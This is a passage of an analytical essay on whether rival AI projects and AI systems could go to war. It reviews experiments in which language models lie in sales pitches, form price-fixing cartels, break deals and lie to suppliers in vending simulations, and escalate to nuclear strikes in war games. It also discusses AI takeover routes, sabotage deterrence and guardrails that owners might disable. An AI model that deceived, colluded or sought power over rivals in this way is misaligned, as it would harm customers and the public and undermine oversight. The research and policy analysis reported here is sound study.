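Rivals may still fight when trade would be better for both. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies Fearon's theory to war between AI systems and people. If two sides each have an even chance of winning resources worth 1, and war would destroy 20% of them, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Any agreement that gives each side more than 0.4 is therefore better for both.

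The two sides may fail to agree if they disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects to get 56% of the original total by fighting, so no split can satisfy both. Two equally confident sides can still agree if neither puts its chances above 62.5%. If AI reduced the destruction to 2%, that limit would fall to about 51%, leaving much less room for misjudgement.

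Goldstein expects such misjudgements partly because there is no record of past wars of this kind, and rival projects would lack one too. Some of his other reasons would not apply to them, such as the possibility that AIs and people analyse evidence in very different ways. Rival projects run by people would also find it easier to limit a war, because two countries could each spare the other's cities and civilians. Goldstein fears that AIs and people would have no such matching targets to spare.

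Trade makes peace more valuable, so Goldstein recommends more of it. But some trades also change the balance of power. His example is the Golan Heights. Israel and its neighbours found it hard to agree on who should have this high ground because it would strengthen whichever side held it. AI chips pose the same problem for rival projects. Selling them to a competitor earns money now, but the competitor can use them to build AI that puts it ahead.

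## What do language models do when they are made to compete?

Researchers have set language models against one another in markets, auctions and war games. The models have lied, fixed prices and fired simulated nuclear weapons, though in some experiments they cooperated. These experiments test parts of the four routes, such as whether rivalry makes a model dishonest or ready to attack. They don't measure conquest itself, because no model could gain lasting control over anyone.

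A model may behave badly in such an experiment for reasons other than competition. It might have done the same with no rival, or the instructions or scoring might have called for that behavior. The model might also have treated the scenario as fiction, where being ruthless hurts nobody.

### Learning to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a second kind of training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each text.

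The tests of the trained models used 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories in each setting, and GPT-4o checked the texts for misconduct. The table shows the model that gained most in each setting. A gain of 6.3 points means the trained model won 56.3% of contests against its untrained version.

| Setting and model | Gain in contests won | Misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
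| Sales (Llama) | 6.3 points | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections (Llama) | 4.9 points | Figures not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections (Llama) | 4.9 points | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media (Qwen) | 7.5 points | Figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media (Qwen) | 7.5 points | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% |

Some of these increases are tiny. The best-selling model misrepresented about one more product in 1,024 than before. El and Zou's abstract pairs that model's sales gain with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but that rise comes from the second kind of training, where sales gained 5.9 points. The 14% rise is only about three more pitches in 1,024. In the social media test, the same training made both Qwen's and Llama's posts more popular, but invented figures nearly tripled for Qwen and fell by 29% for Llama.

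The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by a short biography. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Invented figures in campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source, so dishonesty was not part of the task. It doesn't matter much whether they thought the customers were real, because a misleading advertisement can mislead people either way. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

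It is less clear that competition caused the misconduct. El and Zou did not train a comparison model without competition, and the two competing texts in each round came from the same model. A monopoly that trained its AI to persuade people might get the same result. The test for "disinformation" was also crude. It checked only for figures that were not in the source, so it counted harmless slips and missed lies without numbers.

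This experiment bears on the selection route. If AI development is like breeding, as Drexler suggests, the breeder here was a customer who rewarded some false claims because they could not check them. El and Zou point out that real customers may know more and punish made-up claims. AI companies can also refuse to take part. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election material, though it allowed them to train models for sales and social media.

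Deceiving more does not always help a model win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies models that bid against each other and argues that deceit spreads as they revise their strategies. Even before revising them, the models deceived more than 84% of the time in single-round contests. Telling them that deception was allowed made their bids more deceitful but did not help them win. In longer contests, some of the stronger models won 80% of the time when the instructions did not mention deception, but only 66% when the instructions allowed it. These results give customers or owners who keep the winners no reason to prefer the models that deceive most.

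### Rival shopkeepers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, has models run simulated vending machine businesses in a test called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model runs its business for a simulated year and must handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Andon Labs runs each model five times and scores it by how much money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines and can email one another.

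In summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a vending simulation set on a street in San Francisco. They bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The cut lowered Sol's profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 and gave it a chance to take most of its rivals' customers. Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026).

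Claude Fable 5 went further in some ways. It planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing when it competed with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

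The instructions may explain part of this. In an earlier test, Andon Labs told the models to maximise profits at all costs, and Claude boasted that its price coordination had worked, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. A human manager with that instruction and no fear of the law might also fix prices. But the instruction did not mention cartels, and owners who want profit could easily write something similar. In the experiment described in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, no one suggested collusion either. Models in eight-round auctions could message each other, and every model tested used the messages to agree on prices and enforce the agreement.

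Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the Arena knew they were in a simulation and misbehaved more there than when playing alone. Of the results from these tests, the increase in misbehavior comes closest to showing that rivalry itself makes conduct worse. However, the Arena adds both competitors and email between them, and a model cannot fix prices without another seller. A fairer comparison would keep the rivals and remove the email, or keep the email and give the models separate markets.

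Models did not have to cheat to win. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work, says that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deception.

These tests are mainly relevant to the task route. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies is a small example of an AI seeking power over a rival because power would help with its task. But the competitor could have bought its drinks elsewhere, so the plan fell far short of conquest. In the cartels, rivals instead cooperated at their customers' expense. AIs that can make such deals might have less reason to attack each other, but also more opportunity to act together against people.

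### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), each model led a fictional country with an army and nuclear weapons, whereas the shopkeepers could cheat one another but not use force. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing its rival's choice. Simulated accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more extreme than the model had intended.

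The table shows how often each model reached three levels on this scale, as a share of the 14 times it played a side.

| Model | Small nuclear strike or beyond | Threat to destroy cities or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the first level in 95% of games. This figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a small strike. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents pushed its choices to the top of the scale.

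Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions taken. When one side took an action involving nuclear weapons, even just a warning, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models also misled each other. Claude usually kept its word when little was at stake, but 70% of its actions in the middle of the scale were more aggressive than it had announced. Its rivals could see its record, yet Payne found that they didn't adapt.

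The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, with some limits on empty nuclear threats, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. The score counted military losses but not civilian deaths. Several scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, each side read that its rival was about to launch a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to strike meant certain destruction.

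In the fear route's strike-or-wait example, a project attacks once it thinks an attack on itself is likely enough, and the models in this scenario were told that one was almost certain. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne also found models reasoning that they should act before the balance of power shifted. But one copy of Claude cited "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'" as a reason to press its advantage. These games show that models can follow the logic of preventive war when a prompt gives them a reason to be afraid, but not that they would become afraid without that prompting.

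Claude's remark also suggests that it saw itself as playing a part. The other models had parts to play too, since Payne gave one leader a reputation for caution and the other one for unpredictability and dramatic gestures. Payne found that each model played both leaders in much the same style, so the parts don't explain the differences between models.

The rules don't explain everything either. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although the game lasted 40 turns and one side was slowly losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of a small nuclear strike in 17% of its appearances and lost every time it faced another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them.

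Similarly, in the auction example, attacking makes more sense as the chance of success by permitted means falls. GPT-5.2 held back while recovery was still possible and escalated when the alternative was certain defeat. Payne suggests that training had raised its threshold for using extreme force without ruling such force out. But the scenarios with deadlines were also the ones that threatened the end of a regime or an imminent nuclear attack, so the deadlines may not have caused the escalation. Payne acknowledges this and says that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly.

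### What has changed since 2024

An earlier war game produced less violence. In each run of the experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. The copies could choose from 27 actions, including trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

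All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most did so even in a scenario that began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some justified this with arguments about deterrence and striking first. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out in its summary of the experiment that peaceful actions were more common than escalation.

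The two experiments differ too much to show that models became far more willing to use nuclear weapons between 2024 and 2026. Payne's games began in a crisis, named one side the aggressor and rewarded escalation, whereas Rivera and colleagues included a neutral start and left the nations free to trade. The models have clearly become better at planning against an opponent. Payne's models predicted their rivals' moves fairly accurately, built up reputations and then exploited those reputations.

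The models in the 2024 experiment had less reason to treat the scenario as fiction. Rivera and colleagues did not tell them it was a simulation, and said their actions would have real consequences. The models may still have recognised it as a simulation, because the nations were named after colours.

Neither experiment shows how people would have played the same game. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the crisis. According to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, told Politico that AI seems to understand escalation but not de-escalation and that researchers don't know why.

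### Rivals that hold back

Models sometimes cooperate even when each could gain by competing harder. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested them in two standard games. In one, they shared a network's capacity. In the other, Cournot competition, they acted as firms deciding how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The models tended to cooperate over repeated rounds when one side's gain was not simply the other's loss.

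An example shows what cooperation means in the second game. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is $12 minus their combined output. If each produces four units, the price is $4 and each earns $16, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If each produces three, the price is $6 and each earns $18. But either firm could then raise its output to 4.5 units and earn $20.25, leaving the other with $13.50.

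Cooperating models pass up that extra profit, which counts against the idea that rivalry always drives AI to exploit its opponents. But their customers would pay $6 instead of $4, so restraint between firms can harm others. The paper warns that its results depend on the prompts and models used.

Restraint can also put a model at a disadvantage. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly against hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated. This fits the selection route, since an owner who kept only the winners of such a tournament would discard the most trusting models. But a different mix of opponents could favour different models.

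*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had models manage industries, armies and natural resources in a game that allowed attacks. Models that could see how their neighbours were doing attacked more often, but more of them survived together and they preserved more of their environment. Letting models announce future attacks made extinction less likely but did not reduce the fighting. Some models lied even without permission, and permission to lie mostly increased bluffing rather than betrayal.

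That game tests part of the fear route, because the models had to act without being sure what their neighbours would do. The models were also misled into believing that the resources they shared could grow back. The resources never did, so some conflict may have come from shortages the models had no reason to expect.

### What simulated rivalry can show

A better experiment would give the same model the same task, such as buying a batch of chips, with no obstacle, with a shortage that is nobody's fault, and with a competitor bidding against it. If the model broke rules equally often in the last two conditions, the cause would be the difficulty of the task rather than the competitor. Researchers could also vary whether honest effort can succeed, to test whether models turn to sabotage only when they would otherwise fail. None of these studies makes all of these comparisons.

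The use of fictional scenarios is harder to deal with, because it could bias the results either way. A model may fire nuclear weapons in what it thinks is a game, though it would never recommend this to a real government, or it may behave better than it would in ordinary use because it suspects a safety test. Tests can also cause harm outside the test itself, as happened in the July incident.

Whether a model treats a crisis as real matters less if its owner only wants advice, because the owner could act on the answer either way. A frightened leader would describe the crisis to a tool AI in words, much as Payne did, and that description might matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.2 was restrained in some of Payne's scenarios and used nuclear weapons in others, so a leader who told it that time was running out might get much more aggressive advice.

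The owner route remains almost untested. Payne gave models hostile roles and Andon Labs told its models to make money, but no experiment tested how many models from rival projects would refuse an order to seize power. The simulations also stop at the point where conquest would begin. Payne's games end when one side has gained enough territory, so the winner never has to govern it or defend it against its former rival.

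## Can deterrence or agreement remove the pressure?

The leaders of AI projects can see these dangers too. Governments could threaten to wreck any project that tries to dominate the others, or the competitors could agree to hold back. The nuclear powers used both threats and treaties during the Cold War, and they never fought a nuclear war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a threat of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence, and that if every state expected this, none would try to race ahead. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

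To deter a rival's bid for dominance, a state first has to notice it. Hendrycks suggests watching for thousands of AIs that do AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes a post in which he says he expects this stage to last months and to be noticeable from outside.

The state could then escalate its attacks. It might begin by secretly sabotaging the rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that large data centres are hard to put underground and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

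They give several reasons to believe the threat. A state that fears for its survival has a strong motive to act, and it cannot rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Security at most AI companies is poor, and improving it would slow them down. Spy agencies and military hackers also routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before the rival has done any harm, which makes it a preventive strike, though one that can start small. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, start with mild measures and accept inspections, so that sabotage is less likely to lead to war.

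### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from trying to build superintelligence. They argue that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. A state that finished early could also use its superintelligence to prevent the sabotage.

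Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state from racing depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed and how much the state would lose if it did. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the state, and holding back is worth 0 because its rival would hold back too. If the state races and sabotage stops it, it loses the project and a further *C*. If sabotage succeeds with probability *x*, racing is worth 100(1 − *x*) − *Cx* on average, so the threat deters the state only if *x* is above 100/(100 + *C*). If the state instead expects its rival to win whenever it does not, and values that outcome at −100, *x* must be above 200/(200 + *C*).

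| Extra cost of being sabotaged (*C*) | Chance of success needed if the rival would hold back | Chance needed if the rival would win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 67% |
| 400 | 20% | 33% |

Rehman and his co-authors describe the first row, where only certain failure would make racing pointless. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, doubts that sabotage could make failure nearly certain. If somebody spoils a model's training, developers can go back to a saved version. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them down.

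To make up for unreliable sabotage, a state could threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry. That would move it down the table but also make war more likely. Abecassis adds that leaders who dislike risk might give up racing even when the odds favoured it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway, because the state has to spend money and time on protection, and its refusal to negotiate makes its intentions clear.

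Another difficulty is deciding when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a project can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a war. Abecassis thinks that waiting until AI has taken over AI research would leave almost no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

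That example is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a laboratory had automated its research. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the same is true of any race to superintelligence.

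The victim could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who did it. Secrecy would protect the saboteur from retaliation but would also make it harder to tell the victim what to stop doing.

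### Should projects stay vulnerable?

MAIM works best if each side's projects remain easy to damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

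Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and protecting their own. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could disarm the other, and that MAIM would instead create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

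In the strike-or-wait example, protecting a project makes a first strike against it less attractive but also lets it race ahead without interference. Which danger is greater depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one state control over the rest. In that case, states would have little reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI research done by AI could turn a lead of a few months into dominance, so rivals would fear a project they couldn't attack.

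China's response also depends on what its leaders believe. The IAPS analysis gives about a 70% chance that they will expect an American project to leave China powerless, though it says they may still find such forecasts hard to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of either sabotaging a rival's project or stealing its models.

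The threat of sabotage addresses attempts by one state to dominate others. It does much less to stop a president or company from using AI to seize power at home, since a domestic takeover might not require superintelligence and might not alarm foreign governments until it was over.

### What an agreement would have to check

When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, each could use satellites to count the other's launch silos. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that such counting does not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons. Inspectors could count chips, but they would also need to know how the chips were being used, because the same data centre might run a chatbot for customers in the morning and train a more dangerous model in the afternoon.

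Testing the models is difficult too. Abecassis points out that training a model to write better software may also make it better at AI research, so an agreement could not easily ban one and allow the other. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model after training it. An inspector might therefore approve a model that becomes dangerous a month later. Drexler's essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that objective tests could show whether a project is complying without revealing how its AI works. But tests can cover only the models that inspectors know about.

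Abecassis prefers earlier limits, on the factories that make advanced chips or on how much computing power anyone can gather in one place. These limits are easier to check, but they would also delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and technology that confirms where chips are.

Limits on hardware may not work forever. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. Suppose an agreement limits everyone to a hundredth of the computing power that superintelligence would need today. If better algorithms halve that requirement every year, the limit stops working in less than seven years. Governments could still use that time to improve their defences or negotiate a better agreement.

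Governments also need a reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage would provide one, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can credibly threaten to attack a forbidden project only if it can detect the project, which may require inspections. The National Institute for Public Policy objects that China is behind in important areas and would gain from an agreement that slowed everyone else down while it caught up. The leading state would have the opposite reason to like a freeze, which would preserve its lead.

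Even perfect inspections would cover only what projects build. Somebody could still use a permitted AI for conquest, so an agreement would also need rules about use and a way to detect breaches. For example, a rule against attacking a competitor's networks is hard to enforce if nobody can tell who attacked.

### Promises without enforcement

The best-known steps of September 2026 were voluntary. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on how fast the industry moves, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. President Trump opposed slowing AI development, but he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing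 incidents. These could prevent misunderstandings but do not limit what either side builds.

Voluntary promises can help cautious projects that would hold back if they knew others would too. An outside evaluator might also notice preparations that a company's leaders wanted to hide. But a leader who intends to seize power can sign the same promise, and may gain if competitors keep their word.

Some governments have also promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, especially a weaker state that was falling further behind. They cite as a precedent the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch.

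### One project or several?

Merging projects would leave fewer possible conquerors, but whoever controlled the last project would have nobody of similar strength to stop them.

The formula for many projects shows when a merger would reduce the risk of conquest. Suppose five projects each have a 1% chance of attempting conquest, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success because the others resist. The chance that one succeeds is about 0.5%. If they merge and nobody is left to resist, an attempt might have a 90% chance of success. The merger then reduces the risk only if the new project's chance of attempting conquest is below about 0.55%, so its leaders must be nearly twice as trustworthy as those of a typical project before the merger.

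A joint project could meet this standard if several governments had to approve its important decisions. If two governments each had a 5% chance of supporting a takeover, and their choices were independent, the chance that both would support it would be 0.25%. But a veto is useful only if the other side cannot ignore it. If all the data centres were in one country, its government could seize them with soldiers and run them alone.

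The United States faced a similar problem when it considered international control of atomic energy in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. The authority would spread the plants among countries so that no country could gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations, which added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Rendall and colleagues expect an international monopoly on advanced AI to meet some of the same obstacles.

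In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States race ahead, spend part of its lead on safety, and only then negotiate an international agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would submit and would not attack first. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* criticises a related plan, in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI first and uses its lead to set terms for everyone else. Tegmark argues that good intentions would not help the coalition, because nobody knows how to control such AI. He proposes that the United States and China each set binding safety standards for their own companies. Both have reason to do this because neither wants to lose control of its own AI. They could then persuade other countries to adopt similar standards, and people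 would still benefit from AI that remains a controllable tool.

Tegmark's plan needs less trust than a treaty because each country would be protecting itself. But it protects better against AI that escapes control than against AI that obeys. A government could meet the plan's standards and still use its AI tools to subdue another country.

Instead of forming a single project, several could continue separately and let outsiders inspect them. Projects of similar strength can resist attempted conquest, and each can reveal what it learns about the others. If inspectors stopped half of all attempts in the earlier example, the chance that one succeeded would fall from 0.5% to about 0.25%, the same order of magnitude as the risk in a joint project with two independent vetoes. But the projects would still have reasons to fear one another and cut corners, and thieves would have more places to steal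 from.

Merging projects only within one country may be the worst compromise. It removes domestic competitors that could resist a coup, and leaves foreign governments facing a single national project with more resources. It could still make sense if it made the AI much harder to steal, since a rival that steals the AI becomes another competitor.

### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, would change the AI's design instead of the number of projects (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part of the system would develop theories to explain the data it receives, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could predict how an agent behaves without pursuing a goal itself.

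Even a forecast can affect the world. If an AI predicts that a candidate will lose an election, people may stop supporting the candidate and make the prediction come true. To prevent the AI from gaining hidden influence this way, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it what would happen if it did not exist. They also propose a check that withholds answers likely to influence the world in ways that break ethical guidelines.

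Scientist AI would largely close the task route and might also reduce the temptation to sacrifice safety for speed. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer and more accurate as it gets more computing power, whereas they think today's systems tend to become more deceptive.

The other routes remain possible, because an owner could still ask Scientist AI which of a thousand plans was most likely to defeat a rival, much as one could with the program Karnofsky described in 2011. The ethical check could block the answer, but an owner who controlled the system might remove the check. A project could also use the predictions to direct an agent if it thought its competitors were gaining an advantage by doing the same.

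Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competitive pressure can make developers less cautious, and that some people may deliberately release a dangerous AI for profit or to do harm. They present Scientist AI as a safer path and hope developers and governments will choose it, but they expect some to build agents anyway.

For that case, they suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 5% and an action has an 8% chance of causing serious damage. An owner who is losing to a competitor could raise the limit to 10%, or set the guardrail to ignore damage to the competitor. To protect rivals, somebody other than the owner would have to set the limits and check that the guardrail stays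 on.
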